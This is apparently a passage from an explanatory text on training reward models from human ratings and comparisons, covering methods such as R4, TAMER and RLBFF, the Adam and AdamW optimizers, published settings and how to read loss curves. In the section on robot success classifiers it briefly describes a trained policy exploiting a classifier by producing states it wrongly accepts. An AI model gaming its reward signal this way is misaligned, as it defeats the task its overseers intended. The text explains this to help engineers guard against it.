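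The policy trains on the step scores, so this model needs no further conversion. A network with a separate output for each rating does need one, and the usual choice is the expected rating. Numbering the ratings above from 0 to 4 gives

$$1 \times 0.013 + 2 \times 0.287 + 3 \times 0.590 + 4 \times 0.110 = 2.80.$$

This treats the gaps between neighbouring ratings as equal and, like a Bradley-Terry score, can hide disagreement between raters.

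*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticises the cross-entropy loss for ignoring the order of the ratings, since a 3 should count as closer to a 4 than to a 1. The criticism is fair for a network with separate outputs, where the loss depends only on the probability of the chosen rating. It is weaker for White and colleagues' model, where all the classes depend on the same $R$. In the table, a "very bad" label pushes $R$ down 3.5 times as hard as an "OK" label.

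Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out another problem, which is that the loss pulls segments with the same rating towards the same total reward. If three "OK" segments deserve 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58, the loss is lower when all three get about 0.50. The person's own reward function may therefore not minimise the loss, even if every rating is correct.

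Their alternative, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. At each training step, it takes one segment from each class and ranks the segments by predicted total. The loss is the mean squared difference between the segments' ranks and their ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67$. Ordinary ranks change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so R4 uses a smooth approximation. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that put the classes in the right order. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no mistakes and that the network can represent the person's reward function.

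R4 was tested on simulated robot tasks, with a program generating the ratings. On all three tasks with a fixed dataset, agents trained with R4 learned faster or reached higher returns than agents trained with White and colleagues' loss. On six further tasks, labelling continued during training. On four of these, R4 reached significantly higher final returns than every other rating or comparison method tested.

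### Fitting scores by squared error

If a person gives a score $h$ and the model predicts $\hat{h}$, the simplest loss is the squared error, $(\hat{h} - h)^2$. Its gradient grows with the error, so large scores can dominate training. If a prediction is 10% too low, the loss is 10,000 for a segment with a score of 1,000, but only 0.01 for a segment with a score of 1. By contrast, the gradient of the comparison loss with respect to the reward difference never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

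When the label is pass or fail and the prediction is a probability, training with squared error would be slow to correct the model's worst mistakes. If the model gives a failed attempt a 0.99 probability of success, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the score is only 0.02, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy.

To test scores against comparisons, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparisons with each segment's true total reward and fitted the reward model by squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robot tasks. The researchers attribute this to the scale of the rewards, which varies a lot and makes the scores hard to fit, whereas predicting which segment is better is a smoother problem. On Atari, they clipped the rewards so that the model effectively predicted only their sign, which removed the problem of scale. Clipping would not have suited the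 robot tasks, where the size of a reward matters as well as its sign. The two methods gave significantly different results on individual Atari games, but neither was consistently better.

The scores in this experiment came from a program and contained no human error. An exact score also carries more information than a comparison, since two scores determine which segment is better. The robot result is therefore evidence about how hard the scores were to fit, not about how well people can rate. The experiment also did not include ratings fitted with cross-entropy, which would have avoided the wide range of scores.

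### Signals given while the agent acts

The earliest of these methods fitted human signals by regression. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, in which a trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. A model learns to predict the signal from the agent's situation and action. When a signal arrives, the program adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the signal and the prediction. It makes no adjustment when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied with the policy.

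TAMER needs no separate policy training, because the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. According to the University of Texas at Austin's description of the project, this gives future rewards no weight. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before approving of it. In two test tasks, people without technical training taught agents a good policy in fewer attempts than standard learning algorithms needed.

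Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the simple linear model with a neural network that could learn from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. People react late, so the program has to work out which action a signal refers to. Warnell and colleagues assumed a delay of between 0.2 and 4 seconds, with all delays in that range equally likely. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so each signal became a label for roughly 76 recent steps. The loss for each step is

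$$w\,(\hat{h} - h)^2,$$

where the weight $w$ is the probability that the signal refers to that step. The program stored the signals, about 1,000 per session, and trained on them repeatedly.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. All nine agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. The linear version of TAMER and two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same time. Warnell and colleagues also tried a delay distribution that favoured shorter delays, but it worked less well, probably because trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell. They tested only Bowling, and the same delays may not suit other games.

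### Success classifiers for robots

Many robot tasks have an obvious end state, so a person can label a single camera image as a success or a failure. Singh, Yang and colleagues used such labels on real robots in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019). They trained a classifier on images of successful outcomes and treated images from the robot's own attempts as failures. As training went on, a person labelled some of the images that the classifier rated most likely to be successes. The robots learned to arrange objects, place books and drape cloth in one to four hours of practice.

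The choice of images to label matters because a policy trained on a classifier's output learns to produce whatever the classifier accepts. If the training data has no images of a mug held just above the coaster, the classifier may count that as a success. Requesting labels for the images with the highest predicted probability of success finds such mistakes where the policy is most likely to exploit them.

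A pass/fail classifier gives little guidance to a robot that never gets near success, since it classes every attempt as a failure. Ratings can separate poor attempts from worse ones. In R4's version for continuing feedback, the scale finely separates poor attempts early in training, then merges them into a single "low quality" class once better behaviour appears.

### Labels for steps of reasoning and for software agents

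A solution to a mathematics problem can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, or reach the wrong one because of a single mistake. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI therefore had people mark each step of a model's solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. They collected about 800,000 labels and trained a language model to predict the label at the end of each step, using cross-entropy loss on the label token.

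The score of a solution is the product of the predicted probabilities that its steps are correct. Four steps at 0.95 give 0.81, and changing one of them to 0.2 lowers the score to 0.17. The product also penalises length, so twenty steps at 0.95 give only 0.36. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each problem, the answer was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when they used a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct. They used the scores to choose between finished solutions, not to train a policy.

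For software agents, a program can often supply the label. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, trained a language model to read the record of an agent's attempt to fix a bug and predict whether the fix would pass the project's tests. For each problem, they picked the attempt with the highest probability of "yes" out of 16, which raised the share of problems solved in a standard test set from 20.6% to 32.0%. Tests make labelling easy, but a pass shows only that the code works in the cases they check.

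### Yes/no judgements on stated principles

Like a comparison, a single "good" or "bad" label on a chatbot's answer leaves out the reason for the judgement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, attach each yes/no judgement to a stated principle, such as "accuracy of information" or "clarity". People wrote short reviews of the answers, and a language model extracted the principles and yes/no judgements from these reviews, quoting the text that supported each one.

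Wang and colleagues dropped "partially" judgements, which made up 13.8% of the total. They then kept a principle only if the other annotators had mentioned something similar about the same answer. These filters cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and the majority agreed with the extracted judgement 88.9% of the time.

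The reward model reads the prompt, the answer and a principle, and learns to reply "Yes" or "No". Training a language model to produce one of two words normally uses cross-entropy, which here amounts to the binary loss. The reward is

$$\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}),$$

which is the logit again if the two probabilities add up to 1. A 0.9 probability of "Yes" gives a reward of 2.20. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that this reward gives answers with probabilities near 0 or 1 more influence on policy training than using the probability itself.

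On two public tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the model scored 83.6 and 76.3, compared with 78.5 and 68.9 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same answers. But the researchers chose a principle to give the model for each part of the tests, while the Bradley-Terry model received none. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9, so much of the advantage on JudgeBench depends on picking a suitable principle. Some of the choices are hard to explain, such as "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions.

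### Speed and consistency

White and colleagues asked 20 people to teach simulated robots, spending 30 minutes on two-point ratings and 30 minutes on comparisons. Participants gave 14.0 ratings per minute but 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison involved two clips, so they got through more clips per minute when comparing. But either label carries at most one bit of information, so they provided information faster by rating. Policies trained on ratings were similar to or better than those trained on comparisons. Participants found rating less demanding, though they liked the two methods equally.

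Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on robot tasks. White and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because a two-point rating requires less precision than a score. Longer scales create more room for disagreement, and Wang and colleagues chose yes/no labels partly because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. However, when one of White's co-authors rated a simulated running robot, scales with three to seven points worked better than scales with two or eight, although each result came from only three runs.

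Ratings can also supply comparisons. If a person sorts 100 segments evenly into four classes, 3,750 pairs contain segments from different classes, and each of those pairs implies a preference. These preferences are far from independent, and the ratings don't show which of two segments rated "good" is better. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings for quick progress and switching to comparisons for refinement.

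### Uneven classes and changing standards

Early in training, nearly all of a robot's attempts may be failures. If 95% of the labels are "failure", a model that gives every attempt a 5% chance of success has a loss of 0.199 and is right 95% of the time, without learning anything about the attempts. With comparisons, a model that gives each attempt in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred always has a loss of 0.693. Two failures can also form a useful pair if one comes closer to success.

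Human ratings are often spread unevenly across classes. Eight people rated robot segments for Kharyal and colleagues, choosing how many classes to use. They used between 4 and 12, and some put only one segment in a class. R4 still led to faster learning and higher returns than White and colleagues' loss on both tasks. R4 draws one segment from every class at each training step, so a class with one segment is sampled as often as a class with fifty. This ensures that rare ratings affect training, but it also gives a single mistaken rating a lot of influence.

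A moderate imbalance between "yes" and "no" judgements may do little harm. In Wang and colleagues' data, 64.6% of the judgements were "yes". Discarding judgements until each principle had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" lowered the RM-Bench score from 83.6 to 81.5 and left the JudgeBench score unchanged. But this balancing removed more than half of the data, so the drop could come from having fewer labels.

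A person's standards can also change. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as the agent improves, but they did not test this. If someone calls a clumsy step "good" in the first hour and "bad" in the third, a model trained on both labels will predict something in between. Comparisons are less affected by this because the person judges both clips together. White and colleagues list tiredness and inconsistent ratings as open problems.

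### Do these labels fix the zero?

In principle, pass/fail labels fix the additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined, since a score of zero means that success and failure are equally likely. But the constant depends on how the engineers collected the labels. Randomly discarding half of the failures doubles the odds of success in the training set, which raises the best-fitting logit for every attempt by $\log 2$. An attempt with an even chance of success would then score about 0.69 instead of zero.

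White and colleagues' method doesn't fix a zero point for the scores. It rescales the segments' totals to run from 0 to 1, which removes any constant added to every step's score when the segments are of equal length. R4 doesn't fix a zero point either, because it uses only the order of the totals. In tasks of variable length, both methods therefore carry the same risk as comparisons, even though people rated the behaviour on a scale with a clear "bad" and "good".

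The constant hardly matters for Wang and colleagues' chatbot. Their policy-training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, so any constant added to all the rewards cancels out.

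## What does Adam do, and which settings are used for reward models?

The gradient of the loss gives a direction for each parameter, and a rule called the *optimizer* sets how far the parameter moves. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, multiplies every gradient by the same small number, the *learning rate*, and subtracts the result from the parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam, an optimizer that scales the step separately for each parameter. Adam and its variant AdamW are now the usual choices for reward models.

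### The algorithm

At step $t$, the training program computes the gradient $g_t$ on one batch. Adam then makes five calculations for each parameter $\theta$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
m_t &= \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \\
v_t &= \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 \\
\hat m_t &= m_t / (1-\beta_1^t) \\
\hat v_t &= v_t / (1-\beta_2^t) \\
\theta_t &= \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\hat m_t / (\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon)
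\end{aligned}
$$

The first two lines update running averages of the gradient, $m$, and the squared gradient, $v$. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old gradients fade from these averages. With Kingma and Ba's defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, $m$ covers roughly the last 10 gradients and $v$ roughly the last 1,000.

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. After one step, $m$ is a tenth of the gradient and $v$ is a thousandth of the squared gradient. The third and fourth lines correct this bias, and the correction fades as $t$ grows.

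The last line divides the average gradient by the typical size of recent gradients and multiplies the result by the learning rate $\alpha$, which is 0.001 by default. The small constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero, which can easily come up in a reward model. If the score layer includes a constant term, that term adds the same amount to both answers in a comparison, so its gradient is zero. Without $\epsilon$, Adam would divide zero by zero, and a rounding error of $10^{-10}$ in the gradient would cause a full-sized step. With $\epsilon$, the same error moves the parameter by only 1% of the learning rate.

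### Two steps for one parameter

Suppose a parameter's first gradient is 0.02 and its second is −0.01. With the default settings, Adam makes these calculations:

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| $m$ | 0.002 | 0.0008 |
| $v$ | 0.00000040 | 0.00000050 |
| Corrected $m$ | 0.02 | 0.0042 |
| Square root of corrected $v$ | 0.02 | 0.0158 |
| Change in the parameter | −0.001 | −0.00027 |

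On the first step, the corrected averages contain only one gradient, so the ratio is 1 and the parameter moves by the learning rate. A first gradient of 2 or 0.0002 would have moved it equally far. On the second step, the new gradient is negative, but the average gradient is still positive, so the parameter keeps moving down. This step is about a quarter as long as the first because the two gradients partly cancel in the average.

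Gradient descent with the same learning rate would have moved the parameter down by 0.00002 and then up by 0.00001. Without the bias correction, Adam's first step would have been 0.0032, more than three times the intended size.

### Gradients of different sizes

Gradients in a deep network can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. If one parameter's gradients are typically 0.1 and another's are 0.0001, gradient descent moves the first 1,000 times as far as the second. No single learning rate suits both, because one large enough for the second makes the first overshoot. Adam moves both by about the same distance when their gradients are equally consistent.

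Kingma and Ba's tests of Adam fit this explanation. They trained a logistic regression to classify film reviews by which of 10,000 common words appeared in them. Most words are absent from any one review, so most gradients are zero. Adagrad, an earlier optimizer that also scales each parameter's step, beat gradient descent with momentum by a large margin, and Adam matched Adagrad. On images of handwritten digits, where most features matter in many examples, Adam did about as well as gradient descent with momentum. These tests are similar to reward modelling because the comparison loss reduces to logistic regression when a reward model's features are fixed.

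Adam can move a parameter by more than the learning rate in a single step if that parameter rarely receives a gradient. When the gradient has been zero for a long time and then becomes nonzero, $m$ rises to a tenth of the new gradient but $\sqrt{v}$ rises to only about 3% of it, so the step is 3.2 times the learning rate. In a language model, this can happen to parameters that represent rare words.

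Multiplying every gradient by the same constant doesn't change Adam's steps as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible, because the constant cancels. Summing the losses in each batch therefore gives the same steps as averaging them, provided the batches are of equal size. With gradient descent, summing over 64 pairs would make the steps 64 times as long as averaging would.

### Weight decay and AdamW

Engineers often pull parameters gently towards zero to discourage extreme values. An *L2 penalty* does this by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which adds $\lambda\theta$ to each gradient. *Weight decay* shrinks every parameter by a fixed fraction at each step. The two methods are equivalent for gradient descent once $\lambda$ is rescaled by the learning rate. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that they differ under Adam, because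 Adam also divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$.

If two parameters both equal 1 and have typical gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, a penalty with $\lambda = 0.0001$ adds 0.0001 to each gradient. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam turns this into a pull toward zero of about 0.000001 per step on the first parameter and 0.0001 on the second. There is no good reason for the parameter with larger gradients to get a hundredth of the pull.

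AdamW keeps the decay out of both running averages. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the update is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \alpha\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, which the guide calls typical for language models, both parameters shrink by 0.0001 per step.

Loshchilov and Hutter found that AdamW lowered test error on image classification by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty. It also made the best learning rate and the best weight decay less dependent on each other. The benefit is probably much smaller for a large reward model that trains briefly, because at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a decay of 0.1, weight decay shrinks each parameter by only 0.0035% over 350 steps.

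### Why score differences keep growing

As the reward difference $\Delta$ for a training pair grows, the gradient of its loss shrinks towards zero. The steps of gradient descent shrink too, but Adam divides its steps by the size of recent gradients, so they shrink much less.

A model with one pair and one parameter, equal to $\Delta$, shows how large the effect can be. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 takes about 22,000 steps to raise $\Delta$ from 5 to 10, and another 3.2 million to raise it from 10 to 15. Adam with its default settings takes about 12,000 steps for each increase. Each Adam step moves the parameter by only about 41% of the learning rate because $v$ still contains older, larger gradients.

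Mathematicians have proved a similar result for linear models on *separable* data. For comparisons, separable means that some choice of weights ranks every training pair correctly. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, analysed Adam with $\epsilon = 0$, the whole dataset in every batch, and a gradually decreasing learning rate. They proved that after an initial period the average loss over $n$ examples is at most

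$$\frac{\log 2}{n}\,e^{-\gamma S/4},$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates since then. The constant $\gamma$ is the largest value that the smallest reward difference can reach when no weight exceeds 1 in size. For the average loss to be this low, every reward difference must be at least $\gamma S/4$. The differences therefore grow at least in proportion to $S$, whereas under gradient descent the weights grow only with its logarithm.

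Real training uses a positive $\epsilon$, which eventually slows the growth, as Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. Once the gradients fall to about $\epsilon$, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient and the weights grow only logarithmically. But the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ is far too small to keep scores within a sensible range. A single pair's gradient falls to that level only when its reward difference is about 18.4, and by then the model gives the opposite label a probability of one in 100 million.

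Adam also tends to learn different weights from gradient descent. Suppose the preferred answer scores 3 higher than the rejected one on one feature and 1 higher on another. Starting from zero, gradient descent learns weights in the ratio 3 to 1. Adam moves both weights by nearly the same amount at every step, so they stay nearly equal. This could help if the second feature is a weak but real sign of quality, and hurt if it is a chance pattern in the data. Fan and Szepesvári likewise find that the later drift towards the gradient-descent solution can improve or worsen performance on new data.

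*Implicit Bias* results for training on the whole dataset do not necessarily hold for small batches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) describes datasets on which Adam, using one example at a time, reaches the same solution as gradient descent. The results are also limited because people disagree on some pairs, and the best reward difference for those pairs is finite.

A large model can often match people's choice in every training pair, including the mistaken choices. A linear model generally can if it has at least as many features as comparisons. The score layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 inputs, so it could usually fit about 4,096 comparisons even if the rest of the network stayed fixed. If a model that can fit every comparison trains for many epochs, the spread of its scores depends partly on the learning rate and how long it trained, not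 only on how consistently people answered.

### One training step

A complete training step with AdamW looks like this:

```
given: a batch of pairs, parameters theta, averages m and v, step count t

r_pref = reward_model(prompts, preferred_answers)
r_rej  = reward_model(prompts, rejected_answers)
loss   = mean(log(1 + exp(-(r_pref - r_rej))))

g = gradient of loss with respect to theta     # backpropagation
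if length(g) > 1:
    g = g / length(g)                          # clipping

t     = t + 1
lr    = schedule(t)                            # warm-up and decay
m     = beta1 * m + (1 - beta1) * g
v     = beta2 * v + (1 - beta2) * g * g
m_hat = m / (1 - beta1^t)
v_hat = v / (1 - beta2^t)
theta = theta - lr * m_hat / (sqrt(v_hat) + eps) - lr * decay * theta
```

*Backpropagation* computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss. It combines the effects of both scores on each parameter, because the same network scores both answers. For robot clips, the first two lines would add up the scores of the steps in each clip. Real code computes the loss with a function that avoids overflow, since $e^{1000}$ is too large for the computer to store.

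Clipping limits the length of the whole gradient vector, here to 1. Scaling every gradient by the same amount doesn't change Adam's steps, but clipping still helps when one batch has a much larger gradient than the rest. Suppose a parameter's gradient is usually 0.01 and one batch gives 1. Without clipping, the parameter moves by 3.3 times the learning rate on that step and continues in the same direction for several more. The large gradient also stays in $v$, which cuts later steps to about 30% of their usual size for hundreds of steps. In a short run, the steps could stay smaller until the end of training.

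### Published settings

Reward models range from tiny networks to language models with tens of billions of parameters, and their settings vary with size. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, trained small reward models for simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and traffic. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained reward models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. They used ordinary texts as the preferred examples and made the rejected ones by cutting sentences short, shuffling them or substituting text from another example. Wang and colleagues trained their yes/no model and the Bradley-Terry model they compared it with from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

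| Reward model | Labels | Optimizer | Learning rate | Batch | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two layers of 64 units (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Synthetic comparisons | Adam, no weight decay | 0.001 | Not stated | 1,000 epochs |
| Ten such networks, used to choose pairs (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Synthetic comparisons | Adam with L2 penalty | 0.01 | 16 | 10 steps after each new label |
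| Language models, 70M to 410M parameters (Haque and colleagues) | Original against damaged text | AdamW | 0.00001 | 16 pairs per device | 2 epochs |
| Bradley-Terry model, 70B (Wang and colleagues) | Human comparisons | AdamW | 0.000001 | 128 answers | 1 epoch |
| Yes/no model, 70B (Wang and colleagues) | Judgements from human reviews | AdamW | 0.000002 | 128 answers | 1 epoch |

The 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues is missing from the table because it specifies Adam as the optimizer for the Atari policy but does not specify one for the reward model.

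The learning rates differ by a factor of 10,000. Under Adam, the learning rate is roughly the distance each parameter moves per step, so it should depend on how far the parameters need to move. A small network starts from random weights, which in a layer with 64 inputs are often up to about 0.125 in size. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight needs about 125 steps in the same direction to move that far. A pretrained language model already has useful weights that training only has to adjust. In 350 steps at $10^{-6}$, most parameters can move no more than 0.00035.

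A step of a given size also changes the output of a large network more. Suppose a score layer receives 4,096 inputs, each about 1 in size, and Adam moves every weight in the direction that raises the score. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step could raise the score by 4.1, enough to change a predicted probability from 50% to 98%. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the score would rise by 0.004. If the layer had only 64 inputs, a step at the higher rate would raise the score by 0.064.

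Steps as small as $10^{-6}$ can be lost to rounding. Language models often store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only seven bits for the fractional part, as Haque and colleagues point out in connection with policy training. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size would round back to its old value after every such step. Training programs can avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights.

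The number of epochs also depends on how much compute training takes and how the labels are produced. A thousand passes over a small dataset take little compute for a network with two layers of 64 units, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a known reward function to label the data for their networks. Wang and colleagues stopped after one epoch because earlier studies had found that Bradley-Terry models overfit after that.

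None of these settings were chosen by comparing optimizers. Wang and colleagues tried learning rates of 1, 2 and 3 millionths but used AdamW throughout, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the ensemble's settings from a library's defaults without tuning them. The table is therefore good evidence that Adam and AdamW work for reward models, but no evidence that they work better than other optimizers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted their final reward, a weighted sum of a few features, with L-BFGS instead of Adam. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the loss and searches for a good step length, which suits a small problem where computing the exact gradient takes little compute, but not a language model with billions of parameters.

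### Warm-up and decay

Adam's first step moves nearly every parameter by the full learning rate, in a direction set by a single batch. In a new reward model, that direction also depends on an untrained score layer. *Warm-up* makes the early steps smaller by starting with a lower learning rate and raising it over the first steps. Wang and colleagues used 10 warm-up steps in runs of a few hundred, which makes the first step a tenth of the full size if the rate rises linearly. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) recommends a higher learning rate and a longer warm-up for much larger batches, to avoid instability early in training.

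Many training programs also lower the learning rate towards the end. With cosine decay, the rate after $t$ of $T$ steps is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

which is half the original rate at the midpoint and 15% of it after three quarters of the run. It might seem that Adam doesn't need this, since its steps get shorter when gradients disagree. Kingma and Ba describe this as a form of automatic annealing. But the steps do not shrink to nothing. If a parameter's gradients were pure noise that averaged zero, the typical step would still be about 23% of the learning rate with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, so the parameter would keep jittering around its best value.

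Loshchilov and Hutter trained image classifiers with AdamW and found that cosine decay of the learning rate worked clearly better than either keeping it constant or dropping it suddenly a few times. When Haque and colleagues fine-tuned their language models before reward-model training, they warmed up the learning rate over the first 6% of steps and then used cosine decay.

### Starting the score layer

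The score layer replaces the layer that predicted the next token, so it has no pretrained weights. If all its weights start at zero, every answer scores zero and the loss starts at 0.693. Only the score layer then receives a gradient on the first step, because the gradient for the rest of the network is multiplied by the score layer's zero weights. From the second step on, the whole network can learn.

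Random starting weights let the whole network learn immediately, but they need to be small. With 4,096 inputs of size about 1, independent weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 produce scores with a standard deviation of about 1.3. The model then starts with large but arbitrary score differences, and its average loss is usually above 0.693. Training must first undo these differences, and the large early gradients also change the pretrained weights. Weights a tenth as large would give scores with a standard deviation of 0.13.

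### Low-rank adapters

Adam stores two extra numbers, $m$ and $v$, for every parameter it trains. For a 70-billion-parameter model, at four bytes per number, these averages take up 560 GB, enough to fill seven of the 80 GB processors that Wang and colleagues used. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost by freezing the original weights and training a small correction. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

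$$W + sBA,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale and $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ have 131,072 between them, or 0.8% as many. One of the two usually starts at zero, so training begins with the original model's behaviour.

Haque and colleagues added an adapter to the language model but trained the whole score layer, which had no pretrained weights for an adapter to correct. Their learning rate was 5 to 10 times that of Wang and colleagues. Adapters may tolerate a higher rate because they are trained from scratch, but Haque and colleagues' models were also at least 170 times smaller, so the table cannot show which difference explains the higher rate.

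Adapters can also fail without an error message. In Haque and colleagues' policy training, a widely used library sometimes marked the adapter's parameters as not trainable. The program kept generating text and computing losses, but the policy never changed. Comparing the adapter's weights before and after the first few steps would be an easy way to catch the same mistake in reward-model training.

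## How are the loss curves read, and when has training converged?

Training programs log the loss after every step, and engineers plot it to see whether the reward model is still learning. A loss of 0.6 means little on its own, but for comparison labels, engineers can judge it against the loss of a model that only guesses and the lowest loss any model could reach on new labels, given how often people disagree.

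### Reference levels

A model that gives both items in every pair the same score has a loss of 0.693. A loss above this on new pairs is worse than guessing and usually means the model is confident about pairs it ranks wrongly.

The lower level, or floor, depends on the annotators. Suppose that in every pair, 75% of people would choose the same item. The best possible model predicts exactly that, and its average loss is

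$$-0.75\log 0.75 - 0.25\log 0.25 = 0.562.$$

If 90% of people would choose the same item, the lowest possible average loss on new labels is 0.325, even with a larger network or a longer run.

The training loss can fall below the floor because most datasets contain only one label per pair. Even if the annotator made the minority choice, the loss on that pair is lowest when the model predicts that choice with certainty. A large network can memorise individual labels until the training loss is close to zero. A training loss well below the floor is therefore a sign that the model has memorised choices that another annotator would often have made differently.

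The loss floor is easy to misjudge from annotator agreement. Two people who each make the usual choice 75% of the time agree with each other only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time, so 62.5% agreement between annotators corresponds to a floor of 0.562. Treating 62.5% as the share who make the usual choice would wrongly give 0.66. The floor also depends on how much that share varies across the pairs being compared. If everyone agrees on half of the pairs and people split evenly on the other half, the average share is still 75%, but the floor is only 0.347.

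Extra terms in the loss move both levels. When annotators also record how strongly they prefer an answer, some engineers subtract a margin $m$ from the reward difference. Lambert gives the version from Meta's Llama 2 model:

$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m).$$

Adding a margin of 1 raises the loss for equal scores from 0.693 to 1.313. Penalties on large weights or large scores also raise the total loss. Logging the comparison loss separately, without the margin or penalties, keeps reference levels such as 0.693 valid.

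In a simulation with a known true reward, engineers can calculate the true reward's loss on the labels and compare the model's loss with it. In a sample log from the documentation of imitation, an open-source Python library for learning rewards and policies, the model ranks 90% of pairs correctly, but its training loss is still 0.416. The true reward's loss is 0.00125, so a much lower loss is possible on these labels.

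### Why loss and accuracy can part

Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of each reward difference, while the loss also depends on its size. Suppose a model ranks 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly and all its reward differences have the same size, $d$. Its loss is

$$0.7\log(1+e^{-d}) + 0.3\log(1+e^{d}).$$

| Size of every reward difference | Accuracy | Mean reward difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
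| 0.85 | 70% | 0.34 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.613 |
| 1.8 | 70% | 0.72 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 70% | 1.20 | 0.949 |

With a reward gap of 1.8, the loss is no better than it would be from guessing, although the model still ranks 70% of the pairs correctly. With a gap of 3, the loss is much worse, because each of the 30 incorrectly ranked pairs has a loss of 3.049.

Accuracy can also change while the loss barely moves. If a pair's reward difference falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the pair becomes a new mistake, but its loss rises only from 0.644 to 0.744. If another pair improves from −3 to −0.1, its loss drops by 2.3 and the accuracy stays the same.

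The training loss is the curve to use for finding bugs and setting the learning rate, but it is a poor guide to when to stop training because memorisation also lowers it. The checkpoint to keep is usually chosen by held-out loss, particularly when the size of the scores matters. Held-out accuracy matters more if the scores will only be used to rank answers, for example to pick the best of 16.

When held-out loss rises but held-out accuracy stays level, the scores may be too spread out. Engineers can test this by multiplying all the scores by the constant that gives the lowest held-out loss. In the example with differences of 3, multiplying by 0.28 brings the loss back to 0.611. If rescaling doesn't undo most of the increase in loss, either the ranking has become worse or the model has become too confident on some kinds of pairs and not on others.

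### Common shapes

Several faults produce similar curves, so a curve usually narrows down the causes without settling on one.

| Shape | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at 0.693 | No gradient reaches the network, the two inputs are identical, or the model finds no usable pattern | Train on 20 pairs and see whether the loss approaches zero |
| Jagged | Small batches, or too high a learning rate | Measure several saved versions on the same fixed set of pairs |
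| Training loss falls while held-out loss rises | Memorisation, or overly spread-out scores | Look at held-out accuracy and rescale the scores |
| Held-out loss climbs above 0.693 from the start | Swapped labels in the held-out set, or a different kind of data | Read some of the misranked pairs |
| Sharp drop at the start of each epoch | Memorisation, or a learning rate that restarts each epoch | Compare the loss on training pairs and held-out pairs |
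| Level at the end of the run | The model has fitted what it can, or the learning rate has decayed to almost nothing | Resume from the middle of the run at a constant rate |

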